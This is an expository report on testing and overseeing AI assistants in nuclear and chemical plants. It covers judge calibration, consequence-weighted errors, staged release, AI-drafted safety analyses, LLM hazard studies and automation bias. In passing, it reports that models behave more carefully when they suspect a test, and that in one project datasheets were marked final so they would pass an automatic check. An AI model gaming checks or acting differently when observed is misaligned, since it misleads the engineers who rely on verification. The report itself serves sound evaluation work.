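Expert time is expensive, so many researchers have a second language model compare each answer with a reference answer. Yuchi and colleagues did this for 283 short-answer questions. They told the judge model to accept any answer with the same meaning as the reference, but also that a correct answer should share at least some of the reference's wording. The published prompt contains the two answers but not the question. This method probably works for a term such as "isotopes", but it could be risky for instructions, because "open valve 2" and "close valve 2" share most of their words. The researchers had not yet compared the judge's decisions with those of experts.

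Calibrating a judge means making that comparison and correcting for the errors it reveals. Strahonja and Oreški cite an earlier system, RAG-Check, whose automated judgements matched human ones 91% of the time. That figure alone does not show how many wrong answers a judge accepts. If experts find 90 right and 10 wrong answers in a set of 100, a judge that accepts all the right ones and nine of the wrong ones also agrees with the experts 91% of the time.

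A calibration should therefore measure two rates: how often the judge accepts answers that experts consider right (*a*), and how often it accepts those they consider wrong (*b*). If it accepts a share *q* of all answers, an estimate of the true accuracy is

*p* = (*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Suppose a judge model accepts 98% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If it accepts 90% of an assistant's answers, the assistant's corrected accuracy is (0.90 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40), or about 86%. This correction is accurate only if the two rates are. With only 20 wrong answers in the calibration set, the 40% estimate has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so the plant should add more wrong answers to the set. The plant also has to recalibrate when the judge model changes or the assistant begins to make new kinds of mistakes.

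### Answer quality, grounding and stability

A single accuracy score does not show why an assistant fails. Strahonja and Oreški propose measuring three properties of assistants for renewable energy, using a method intended for people without deep AI expertise.

| Property | What testers measure | Example for a wind-turbine assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | Correctness, relevance, completeness and coherence | Does the answer give every step for locking the rotor? |
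| Grounding | Quality of the search, accuracy of citations, and agreement with the sources | Does the cited page support the stated wind-speed limit? |
| Stability | Consistency, match between confidence and accuracy, resistance to difficult inputs, and suitable refusals | Does the limit stay the same when a technician rewords the question? |

Testers can measure an assistant's citations by precision, the share of citations that support the claims attached to them, and recall, the share of important claims that have a supporting citation. If an answer makes five important claims and cites one source for each of four, but only three of those sources support their claims, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Testers need both measures because an assistant can achieve high precision by citing very little.

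Testers also check whether the assistant's stated confidence matches its accuracy. They group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the percentage of its answers that are correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Suppose an assistant states 95% confidence in 200 answers but gets 85% of them right, and states 60% confidence in another 100 and gets 60% right. The error is (200 × 10 + 100 × 0) / 300, or 6.7 percentage points. All of this error comes from the 95% group, whose answers an engineer is least likely to check.

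Testers should report the properties separately because an assistant can do well on one and badly on another. An assistant that always quotes the superseded pump manual, for example, is consistent and faithful to its source but wrong. The Zagreb method is a proposal drawn from earlier research, and Strahonja and Oreški report no trial of it. They limit it to text, so a plant would need other tests for calculations and numerical data.

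### Weighting errors by consequence

Two assistants can be equally accurate but pose very different dangers. Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 maintenance questions and get 900 right. Experts assign a weight of 1 to a minor error such as a misspelt part name, 10 to an error that causes rework, and 1,000 to one that could weaken a safety function.

| Result | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
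| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Minor errors (weight 1) | 90 | 80 |
| Errors causing rework (weight 10) | 10 | 15 |
| Errors that could weaken a safety function (weight 1,000) | 0 | 5 |
| Total weighted score (lower is better) | 190 | 5,230 |

Assistant B's weighted score is about 28 times as high, but this ratio depends on the weights, which are a matter of judgement. If the most serious errors count for 100 instead of 1,000, the ratio falls to about four. The experts should set the weights before they see the results. The plant should also publish the number of serious errors separately, so that readers can see the danger without accepting the weights.

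The comparison is uncertain because there were only five serious errors. If both assistants were equally prone to such errors, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that one of them made all five. Testing them on more questions where a mistake would be serious would help show whether they differ.

EPRI's weights reflect difficulty, not the harm a wrong answer could cause. A question about which valve isolates a pump may be easy, but a technician who acts on a wrong answer can be injured.

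### Hazards that the question does not mention

Some of the most serious errors are omissions, such as when an assistant carries out a request correctly but overlooks a danger elsewhere in the material. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control robots for this kind of failure. Each of its eleven tasks, six in a laboratory and five in a family kitchen, begins with an instruction that sounds harmless, but a label, a sample record, the layout of the scene or the robot's own earlier action shows that following it would cause harm. The only safe response is to decline and tell a person.

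In early versions of the benchmark, models often suspected a test when they met a hazard immediately, so the researchers now put one or two harmless tasks before each hazardous one. *LABSHIELD* (2026) also tests hazard recognition in laboratories, across several levels of risk. It notes that the hazards are often hard to see, as with transparent glassware.

A plant can apply the same idea to documents. A tester might ask for a routine work package to replace the gasket on pump P-12 and attach a maintenance record showing that one isolation valve does not close fully. An answer that lists every normal step but does not address the faulty valve should count as a serious error. The tester should mix such requests with ordinary ones and word them as a busy planner would, because a model may be more careful when a request looks like a test.

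### Staged release

After these tests, a plant can introduce the assistant in stages so that early mistakes do little harm. An assistant that sorts condition reports is a useful example because the plant already has thousands of old reports with known outcomes.

**Past cases.** The assistant sorts old reports, and experts compare its priorities with what the plant later learned about each defect. The plant has to remove any document written after the report's date, or the assistant may find the later investigation and copy its conclusion. The plant can also choose the reports so that a large share involve serious defects. If the assistant recognises all 200 serious defects in a test, its miss rate for similar defects is below 1.5% by the 3/*n* bound.

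**Running alongside existing practice.** The assistant then sorts new reports while staff continue to sort them as before, without seeing its output. This shows how it handles current equipment, wording and workload. When the assistant and staff sort a report differently, an expert decides which answer is right without knowing which came from the assistant. The expert should also check a sample of the reports they sorted the same way, since both can make the same mistake. Even 20 weeks at 100 reports a week may bring only about two serious defects, so this stage cannot replace testing on past cases.

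In a limited pilot, one team begins to use the assistant's output. This is the first stage at which the plant can learn whether staff follow bad suggestions, ignore good ones or stop reading the reports marked as minor. Before the pilot starts, the plant should write down which reports are included, how long the pilot will last and what would end it, such as one missed serious defect. A second person should keep checking the reports that the assistant marks as minor. EPRI Journal recommends that utilities begin with uses in which errors are easy to detect and have little effect, such as summaries and question answering. Sorting defect reports fits that description only while the second person is checking them.

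### Retesting after changes

Changing an assistant's model, prompt or documents can make it worse at part of its job even as its average score rises. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) provides an example from nuclear power. The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google that can read images, on 14 past papers of the NRC's engineering fundamentals exam for reactor operators. They then fine-tuned it on other questions from the NRC's question banks and added retrieval from US Department of Energy handbooks.

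| Version | All 697 questions | 561 text-only questions | 136 questions with a figure | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.9% | 47.2% | 71.3% | 0 of 14 |
| Original with retrieval | 62.3% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 0 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned | 75.6% | 78.1% | 65.4% | 4 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned with retrieval | 79.8% | 82.5% | 68.4% | 8 of 14 |

The best version gained 35 points on text-only questions but scored slightly below the original model on questions with a figure. The margin of error for the figure questions is about eight points, so the decline may be due to chance, but the large improvement did not extend to them. Plant staff who looked only at the overall score would have no reason to suspect this difference.

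One change to an assistant can also alter the effect of another. Before fine-tuning, the model did about two points better when Hwang and colleagues split the handbooks at section headings than when they cut them into fixed-length pieces. After fine-tuning, fixed-length pieces were about two points better. The researchers conclude that developers should not choose a splitting method with the original model and then keep it for the fine-tuned one.

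A plant should rerun the full test after any change to the model, the prompt or the search settings, and compare the versions question by question. If a new version corrects 20 answers but gets 12 wrong that were previously right, the score rises, yet one of those 12 might concern an isolation valve. When only a document changes, the plant can rerun the questions that depend on it and a short list of questions that the assistant must always get right. It should also keep some questions hidden from the developers and replace them from time to time. Otherwise the developers may gradually adjust the assistant to the test, raising its score without improving it in daily use.

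### "It passed, so it is fit for use"

The reactor operator exam is a good test of this inference because the regulator set its pass mark for people who wanted to run reactors. Candidates needed at least 80%, without rounding up. The best version of the model passed 8 of 14 exam papers and scored 79.8% overall (95% interval: 76.6% to 82.6%). Hwang and colleagues do not claim that it passes the exam.

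A single 50-question paper would have been a poor basis for a decision. A candidate with a true accuracy of 80% passes about 58% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 75% passes about 26% of the time. Given four papers, the weaker candidate has about a 70% chance of passing at least one. A supplier that reports a pass should therefore also say how many papers and versions it tried.

A secure pass would still cover only part of the job, because the exam leaves out emergency procedures and the rules and technical limits of a particular plant. Human candidates must also pass a separate site-specific exam and an operating test before they get a licence.

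The score may also reveal less about a model than about a person. Someone who understands a cooling circuit in words can usually follow a simple diagram of it, so examiners can infer some skills from others. The fine-tuned model's gains on text-only questions did not carry over to questions with figures. Its average also concealed a weakness on the 2015 paper for boiling water reactors, where the best fine-tuned version scored 11.3 points below its average for that reactor type, compared with 3.7 points for the original model. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the training questions covered some of the paper's topics poorly, and they warn that an assistant would be no less confident on such topics.

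A plant that tests the assistant on its own realistic questions also needs to set a pass mark that reflects the harm the remaining errors could do, and to gather evidence about the people who will use the assistant. A serious failure can rule out a pilot without that further evidence. If the assistant leaves an isolation valve out of a work package during the tests on past cases, the plant already has enough reason not to start the pilot.

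## Drafting safety documents and hazard studies

An assistant that drafts safety documents doesn't operate any equipment, but engineers run the equipment according to those documents. A safety analysis describes a facility, identifies what could go wrong, and specifies the limits and protective equipment that keep the risk acceptable. Test crews and procedure writers later copy numbers from the analysis.

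### The Idaho drafting study

Idaho National Laboratory has published a detailed trial of such an assistant. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used it to draft one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for DOME, a test facility for reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. They assumed DOME housed a generic gas-cooled reactor that exists only as a design. The chapter describes the plant and site and outlines the safety case, the structured argument that the facility is acceptably safe.

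The drafting tool was a pre-release version of Microsoft's Generative AI for Permitting Solution Accelerator. It divides the work among several agents that plan, research, write and review, and it retrieves passages from design descriptions, engineering calculations and hazard evaluations. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, because the laboratory's government cloud did not allow the tool to use a newer one.

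The researchers also gave two newer chatbots the same prompt for the chapter's section on the facility's major structures. They scored the three results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Measure | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
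| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

One error shows how a low correctness score can translate into a safety risk. The design document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a test pressure of 10 pounds per square inch. Both chatbots gave this limit correctly, but the Microsoft tool wrote 10,500, a figure that none of the source documents supports. If a test crew used that figure, a building that leaked 9,000 cubic centimetres per second would pass despite exceeding the real limit by 64%.

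A score of 5 did not guarantee consistency either. Claude's section describes a protection system that shuts the reactor down when two out of four channels signal it to, but lists only three channels. Sinha Roy and colleagues quote this passage as an example of good technical detail and do not mention the mismatch. The source documents may contain the same contradiction, or the passage may leave out a fourth channel.

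Suppose each channel independently fails on 1 demand in 100. A two-out-of-four system fails only if at least three channels fail, which happens about once in 250,000 demands. A two-out-of-three system fails if at least two channels fail, which happens about once in 3,400 demands. An analyst who assumed four channels without checking could therefore underestimate the reactor protection system's probability of failure by a factor of about 75.

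The scores are qualitative and cover only one section. The comparison changed the surrounding software as well as the model, so the model may not explain the whole gap. People also make errors when drafting, but the study doesn't count the errors in a first draft written by people. The report also identifies the Claude model inconsistently, as Sonnet 4.6 in one place and Sonnet 4.5 in another.

### How the retrieval settings changed the draft

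The Microsoft tool lets users adjust how it splits documents and how many passages it gives the model. The researchers changed five settings one at a time and regenerated the section on major structures.

| Setting (starting value) | At the lowest value tried | At the highest value tried |
|---|---|---|
| Passage length (1,200 tokens) | 300: detailed on the reactor building, thin on everything else | 2,400: described the reactor building twice in almost the same words |
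| Overlap between passages (180 tokens) | 0: did not reliably reach the later structures | 360: repeated its opening near the end |
| Neighbouring passages added (1) | 0: generic descriptions | 2: smoother text, with placeholders where dimensions belonged |
| Passages allowed per document (4) | 1: generic text | 8: more detail on subsystems, but "[Facility Name]" left unfilled |
| Minimum relevance (80%) | 20%: plausible features with no clear source | 100%: wind and snow loads missing |

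Omissions and plausible additions are more dangerous than repetition and unfilled placeholders, which are easy to spot. With no overlap between passages, the draft could omit the cooling systems without leaving a visible gap. With a low relevance threshold, decontamination facilities and a secondary control centre appeared in the draft. Many nuclear sites have both, so a reviewer might not check whether this one does.

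Another plant could use these results to decide what to test, but could not simply copy the settings. The researchers repeated the runs only for the neighbouring-passages setting, three times for each value. Because the model draws its tokens at random, some of the differences in the table could have appeared between two runs with identical settings.

### What the safety analysts found

Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the chapter the Microsoft tool had drafted. They found features from other kinds of reactor, including control by boric acid and an emergency core cooling system, neither of which the generic design relies on for safety. One reviewer objected to the stated thermal power of 600 megawatts, 30 times the maximum that DOME can host. Counting a nonexistent cooling system in a safety analysis overstates how well the reactor is protected.

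The analysts also found the overview sections wordy and too detailed, while the chapter contained few of the numbers they expected. Some sections described the content they should have included instead of providing it. Parts of the prompts and of the agents' conversations with each other had ended up in the text.

A developer could remove the causes of several of these faults. The software that indexed the source documents could not read tables or images, which held many of the missing parameters. A feature for checking consistency across sections was not working. The project team had written the prompts without the safety analysts. Other gaps arose because the reactor's designers had not yet settled values such as the shutdown margin, which measures how firmly the control system can hold the reactor shut down. A better model could not supply these values, but it should flag that they are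 missing.

Despite these faults, the analysts estimated that starting from this draft could halve the effort of writing the document. The report calls the saving "demonstrated", but nobody timed one team with the draft and another without it. The researchers also had no approved document in the same format to compare with the draft. They expected a newer model to do better, and the chatbots' scores support that. A plant would still have to measure the time its own analysts spend checking and correcting drafts.

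### 208 pages in a day

In March 2026 the US Department of Energy (2026) announced a second demonstration. Gordian, a tool from the New York company Everstar, converted the preliminary safety analysis for the Idaho laboratory's generic gas-cooled reactor into the equivalent of sections of an NRC licence application. It generated the 208-page document in one day, a task the department says normally takes a team four to six weeks. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes the demonstration as a proof of concept for chapter 5 of an application.

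The task was narrower than Idaho's. Gordian started from an existing safety analysis, so a reviewer could in principle trace each statement back to the original. Gordian also listed information that an NRC application would need and the original lacked. That list may be the most useful part of the output, because engineers can use it to see what work remains.

The department says "an expert" evaluated the pages for accuracy, missing information, consistency and grammar, and found quality, rigour and depth, but Everstar (2026) attributes the praise to "expert reviewers". Neither announcement gives the number of errors or the hours of review. At ten minutes a page, one person would need about 35 hours, so the whole job would take roughly a working week rather than a day, which would still be a large saving. At two minutes a page, the review would take about seven hours, but the reviewer could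 hardly trace every number to its source.

The department was still developing a rubric for grading Gordian's output when it made the announcement. It also cited a study in which its reactor innovation centre said AI could cut both drafting time and regulatory review cycles by as much as 50%. The February report from Idaho does not measure how long a regulator takes to review an AI-written document. A weak draft might lengthen the review, since the regulator would have to send back more questions.

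### "It only drafts, so it is not safety-related"

A supplier or plant manager might argue that a drafting assistant needs little assurance:

1. The assistant sends no commands and performs no safety function.
2. A system is safety-related only if it performs a safety function or can disable one.
3. A qualified person reviews every draft before the plant uses it.
4. The review removes every error that matters.
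5. The assistant is therefore not safety-related, and the plant need not know how often it is wrong.

The assistant performs no safety function, but a wrong number in a document can still weaken one, as in the example of the feed valve that technicians tested too rarely. If the leak limit of 10,500 were used in the test procedure, the containment could leak almost twice as much as permitted and still pass every test.

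The argument therefore depends on the review. A plant's rules can ensure that a review takes place, but only evidence can show whether it removes every important error. Suppose a draft contains 20 wrong numbers and the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each one. On average two survive, and the chance of catching all 20 is only 12%. Even a reviewer who catches 99% of errors has an 18% chance of missing at least one. These figures cover only errors that appear on the page, not hazards missing from the draft, which give the reviewer nothing to check.

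Defenders of the argument can fairly object to treating the assistant like a shutdown system, since human authors make mistakes too and plants do not calculate a failure rate for each engineer. But a plant requires its engineers to have relevant training and experience, and its staff can ask an author why a limit is 5,500. The assistant will also give an explanation when asked, but it may not have used that reasoning to arrive at the number.

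A weaker, more defensible conclusion is that a drafting assistant needs no safety integrity level, but the document it helps produce needs as much assurance as any other safety analysis. The plant's operator would then need evidence about the draft and the review together.

### Does drafting build understanding?

*Fission for Algorithms* (2025), by Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, raises an objection that even a perfect review would not answer. The report, published by the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the AI industry, argues that the main purpose of nuclear licensing is not to produce documents, and that writing the analysis is a way to ensure that the people responsible for a risk understand and control it. It cites the British nuclear regulator's principle that operators must demonstrate effective understanding of a site's hazards through systematic assessment.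 An engineer may approve a finished leak limit without learning which accident determines it, but would have to learn this to derive the limit.

They also argue that the drafts will contain subtle errors, and that checking them properly could take longer than writing the document without AI. Their evidence on accuracy is dated, and includes a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly. That test measured recall of general facts rather than drafting from supplied documents. On review time, they cite a 2025 study by the research organisation METR in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. The Idaho analysts estimated the opposite effect, but they did not measure it, and the METR result comes from software development. The time needed to check an AI-written safety analysis is therefore still uncertain.

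Guerra and Khlaaf also rely on a 2025 NASA review by Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who found no substantiated evidence that language models can write suitable safety-case arguments. Graydon and Lehman also found no studies that compared the costs of different ways of producing such arguments, or that measured how automation affects the people who supervise it.

Even perfectly accurate drafts could leave analysts with a poorer understanding of the plant's hazards. Suppose a chapter takes 200 hours by hand: 60 to collect data, 60 to work out how each hazard is controlled and 80 to write. If an assistant did all the writing, halving the total would still require cutting another 20 hours from collecting or reasoning, plus the time analysts spend checking the draft. Little understanding is lost if those hours come from collecting, but taking them from reasoning saves money on work that the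 regulator wants the plant to do.

The Idaho report does not break its estimate down in this way. It notes that the project team achieved the saving without any nuclear safety specialists. The report presents this as an advantage, but on Guerra and Khlaaf's view it is a warning sign, because the people who shaped the draft were not the ones who had to understand the risk.

Developers and agencies answer mainly that experts stay in charge. The Department of Energy summarises its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, experts validate". Everstar's chief executive, Kevin Kong, said the Gordian demonstration proves that AI can meet the industry's standards. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that Nicholas Buggs, an IT official at the NRC, told a symposium that subject-matter experts take part throughout the agency's own AI work and always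 validate the outputs. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB enters brave new world of generative AI for safety* (2026) reports that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons sites, issued a directive in December 2025 on using generative AI "without undue risks".

These replies address errors better than understanding, since someone can validate a conclusion without being able to derive it. They are most convincing for conversions like Gordian's, provided the engineers responsible already understand the original analysis, and least convincing when the assistant decides what could go wrong.

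The replies also depend on the experts keeping a real role, which is the agencies' main answer to Khlaaf. Asked about Energy Department slides on AI in nuclear licensing, she said that the plans included "the elimination of human intervention", according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. The AI Now Institute has since called for a federal ban in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*. A complete ban would also cover converting a finished analysis into another format, where the argument about understanding is weakest.

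### Hazard studies in process plants

Chemical and oil companies usually identify what could go wrong in a plant through a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of designers, operators and safety specialists divides the plant diagram into sections called nodes. At each node, the team combines guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with properties such as flow, pressure and temperature to describe deviations from normal operation. For "no flow" from a cooling-water pump, the team might list a tripped motor and a closed valve as causes, overheating as the consequence, and a low-flow alarm as an existing safeguard. It then decides whether the plant needs more protection. The discussion matters as much as the worksheet that records it, because an operator may remember, for example, that the alarm was once out of service for a month.

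Language models can fill in such worksheets quickly. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote a HAZOP for an ammonia plant design. The HAZOP covers 16 nodes, 67 deviations and 72 scenarios, and rates 59 of its 104 initial risks as high or very high. The study labels every entry as an agent's proposal. No HAZOP team has met to accept the ratings, so the worksheet's accuracy is unconfirmed.

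### Spurious and missed hazards

A fair comparison with experts needs to count both the spurious scenarios an assistant produces and the real hazards it misses. Suppose experts list 40 real hazards and an assistant lists 34 scenarios. Nine of these are on the experts' list, three are real hazards the experts overlooked, and 22 are spurious. The assistant has missed 31 of the experts' 40 hazards. Spurious scenarios waste time and may make the real ones harder to notice. Missed hazards are worse, because nobody will design protection against them.

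Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) measured the first problem in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* They gave the same plant diagram and prompt to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model, then compared the worksheets with one prepared by an expert. All four models scored above 86% for textual similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios made sense. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet, of which 22 to 28 would not have made sense at those rates.

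Text with such errors can still get a high similarity score, because two opposite statements about a valve share most of their words. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) found a similar weakness in other engineering documents. The models' text closely resembled experts' text by an automatic measure, but manual comparison revealed premature requirements, unsupported estimates and needless detail.

The models in Lee and colleagues' study also relied heavily on procedural safeguards, such as telling an operator to check a gauge. A procedure works only if someone follows it in time, while a relief valve opens without operator action. A team that accepted the models' suggestions could end up with a long list of safeguards and little physical protection. The four models are now old, and newer ones may produce more valid scenarios, but the study's method of judging validity separately from wording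 is still useful.

In a small manufacturing case, the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS had people review a description of the system, then used retrieval to help a model propose hazards. The institute reports that this produced better hazards than an ordinary language model and took less expert effort than a traditional workshop, but found a less complete set than experts working alone.

Models can also find what experts have missed. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for identifying how each component or process step could fail and tracing the consequences. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* applied it to software that helps plan radiotherapy. The models suggested 79 failure modes that earlier expert analyses had not identified. Three exceeded the study's threshold for high risk, all of them connected with unclear roles and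 accountability. At ten minutes per suggestion, a panel would need about 13 hours to review all 79, which seems worthwhile when a missed failure could injure a patient. The 79 include only what the models added, so they do not show how many of the experts' failure modes the models would have found without help.

Ranking failures is harder than listing them. An FMEA team usually scores each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, notes that language models speed up the writing of an FMEA but estimate these scores inconsistently. A one-point difference can decide whether a failure gets attention. The radiotherapy study treated products above 125 as high risk, so a failure with scores of 6, 5 and 5 would qualify with a product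 of 150, but lowering the last score to 4 would reduce the product to 120.

A third method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), looks for harm that unsafe control could cause even when no component has broken. For each control action, analysts ask whether harm could follow if the action is missing, is not needed, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or ends too soon. A system with 20 control actions therefore needs 80 checks, which makes help from software attractive.

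The results for STPA and related hazard analyses again favour a model as a partner rather than a replacement:

- Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, had an analyst question ChatGPT about the causes of hazards in three versions of a simple system. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, gives the share of useful responses as 64%.
- Siddique also cites a study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed.
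- *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) compared ChatGPT with published expert analyses of emergency braking in cars and of electricity demand management. It found that closer interaction between analyst and model may do better than experts alone.
- Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, let ChatGPT and Gemini work without help and found weaknesses in both.

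Most of these studies used models that are now outdated, so their percentages are weak evidence about current products. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, had Claude Opus 4.1 write scenarios about a ruptured tube in a reactor's steam generator, then analyse how operators might err in them. Two experts in the method independently reviewed the analysis, which showed substantial knowledge of the field. But because the model also wrote the scenarios, the test could not reveal any it had missed, and a better model would not remove this problem. To count missed hazards, a tester needs a list from outside the model, such as past incidents or a separate expert analysis.

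### Who should list the hazards first

When a team sees an AI draft may matter as much as the quality of the model that wrote it. Siddique argues that a team that starts from an AI draft tends to stay within the draft's categories, spends most of its time checking what is already there, doubts hazards that only people have noticed, and gets less time from managers who have seen the draft appear in minutes. Siddique models these effects as multiplying one another.

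Suppose a team working alone finds 80 of 100 real hazards and an assistant finds 50. If they work separately, and the hazards one misses are no harder for the other to find, together they find 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 90%. Now suppose the team sees the assistant's list first, and each of the four effects cuts the team's own detection rate by a tenth. That rate falls to 0.8 × 0.9⁴ = 52%, and the combined list covers about 76 hazards, fewer than the team would have found without the assistant. If each effect cuts the rate by only a twentieth, the combined list covers about 83 hazards, slightly more than the team would have found alone.

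Siddique's paper is theoretical, and no experiment has established how large these effects are in a hazard study. The benefit of working separately is probably smaller than in the example, because some hazards are hard for both people and models to identify. Still, the precaution is easy to take. A HAZOP team can complete its own list for a node, then ask the assistant for causes and deviations it has missed. This order also answers part of Guerra and Khlaaf's objection, since the team has already reasoned through the hazards. It saves less time than starting from a draft, so a company that wants both the time saving and the understanding has to decide for which nodes a draft is acceptable.

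The software around the model needs its own hazard study. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to assistants that help with hazard analysis. It identifies unsafe actions such as failing to log a call to the model, attributing results to the wrong model version, and sending out a report with unresolved validation errors. Each leads to a constraint, for example that the software must block any report with unresolved errors.

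The ammonia project shows why a written instruction is not enough. Its rules required every completed equipment datasheet to remain a draft until someone had checked it. But a reviewer found datasheets that had been marked as final to pass an automatic check. An engineer who relied on that label could have ordered equipment based on values nobody had verified.

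## What human experts can and cannot catch

A person noticed the mislabelled datasheets in the ammonia project, and most plants that use an assistant rely on someone to notice its errors. Oversight means that a qualified person examines an assistant's work and can correct, reject or stop it. Some forms of oversight can catch more errors than others.

### Four forms of oversight

| Form | What the person does | What it depends on most | What it lets through |
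|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | Reads every answer before anyone uses it | Enough time for each answer | Errors that look right |
| Sampling outputs | Checks a random share of the answers | A way to recall bad work that is already in use | Most individual errors |
| Supervising with power to stop | Watches the assistant work and intervenes | Time to react, and the skill to take over | Errors that take effect before the supervisor reacts |
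| Independent verification | Works out the answer without having seen the draft | A second qualified person and a separate source | Errors in the data that both sides used |

All four forms need competence, time, an independent source of truth and the authority to refuse. To review a torque for pump P-12, an engineer has to know that lubricated bolts take less torque than dry ones, and have time to open the manual. The plant's register of current documents can show whether the assistant used the revision in force. The engineer must also be free to reject the answer and hold up the job. Stein (2026) warns in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on nuclear safety reviews from the US think tank the Breakthrough Institute, that a formal duty to review is not enough if schedule pressure or managers penalise people who challenge the software.

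Sampling is mainly a way to measure the error rate. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a reviewer checks 100 at random, the sample will contain about five of the errors, and the other 45 or so will stay in use. The reviewer can estimate that the error rate is around 5%, give or take four percentage points.

Supervision fails when events move faster than the supervisor can check them. Stein gives the example of US Patriot missile crews in Iraq, who killed three people in 2003 by firing on two friendly aircraft that the system had classified as threats. A later analysis attributed the errors to unwarranted trust in the classifications, which the crews had not been trained to verify independently. *Agentic AI systems in electrical power systems engineering* advises developers to have a person approve the intermediate steps at first, as in the Greek grid study, and to loosen that control only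 after pilot or field tests.

### "An expert checks everything, so the assistant need not be reliable"

Agencies and suppliers often answer concerns about errors by pointing to expert review. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A qualified expert reviews every answer before anyone acts on it.
2. The expert recognises nearly every wrong answer.
3. The expert stays as careful when errors are rare as when they are common.
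4. The expert does not share the assistant's mistakes.
5. Almost no errors get through, however often the assistant is wrong.

The first premise depends partly on staffing. At five minutes each, 1,000 answers take 83 hours to review. An expert with 20 hours can either check 240 of them properly or spend 72 seconds on each of the 1,000.

The second premise depends on the kind of error. If an assistant gives *N* answers, a share *e* of them is wrong and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, the number of errors that get through is

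*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

If 1,000 answers contain 50 errors, a reviewer who catches 90% of them misses 5. That rate might be realistic for obvious errors, such as a torque in the wrong unit or a valve that the plant does not have. A plausible error, such as 360 N·m instead of 300, gives the reviewer less reason to stop and check. If all 50 errors are plausible and the reviewer catches 60% of them, 20 get through. Both percentages are assumptions, and a plant would have to measure its own.

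The formula also shows that the conclusion does not follow even with a good reviewer, because the number of missed errors depends as much on the assistant's reliability as on the reviewer's. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors misses 5 if the assistant makes 50, and 20 if it makes 200.

### Why reviewers may catch fewer of the rare errors

The third premise assumes that a reviewer's catch rate is fixed. Suppose that 80% of wrong answers look odd to an experienced engineer, but so do 10% of right ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 135 look odd, and 40 of those are wrong. If the supplier then improves the assistant so that only 5 answers in 1,000 are wrong, about 104 still look odd, but only 4 of those are wrong. At ten minutes per investigation, finding one error takes about half an hour with the original assistant and more than four hours with the improved one.

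Many engineers would respond to the improved assistant by investigating less. If their catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, 2.5 of the assistant's five errors get through, five times the 0.5 expected at the old catch rate. The plant is still better off than it was with the earlier assistant.

Stein calls this learned carelessness. He suggests that a 95% accurate aid may cause its most serious failures after users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. Success at reviewing the aid's output in the first month of a pilot is therefore weak evidence that review will still work in the second year.

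### Checking against the assistant's own citations

Even a reviewer who opens every citation depends on the assistant, which chooses what the reviewer reads. Suppose that 20 of the 50 errors misstate the cited passage. The other 30 occur because the assistant used the wrong source, such as a superseded manual or the manual for a similar pump, or because the search missed a relevant record. A reviewer who follows the procedure perfectly, comparing each answer with its citation, catches only the first 20 errors, or 40%.

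Adding a second reviewer helps only if that person checks the answer in a different way. If two reviewers each caught 90% of 50 errors independently, an average of half an error would remain. If both rely on the assistant's citations, they both miss the same 30 errors. To catch those, at least one reviewer has to start from the equipment number, look up the current documents in the plant's register and search the maintenance history without the assistant.

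### Experiments in cockpits and control rooms

Psychologists were studying these failures long before language models existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. It can cause errors of omission, where a person misses a problem the machine did not flag, or errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students worked through a simplified flight simulation with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

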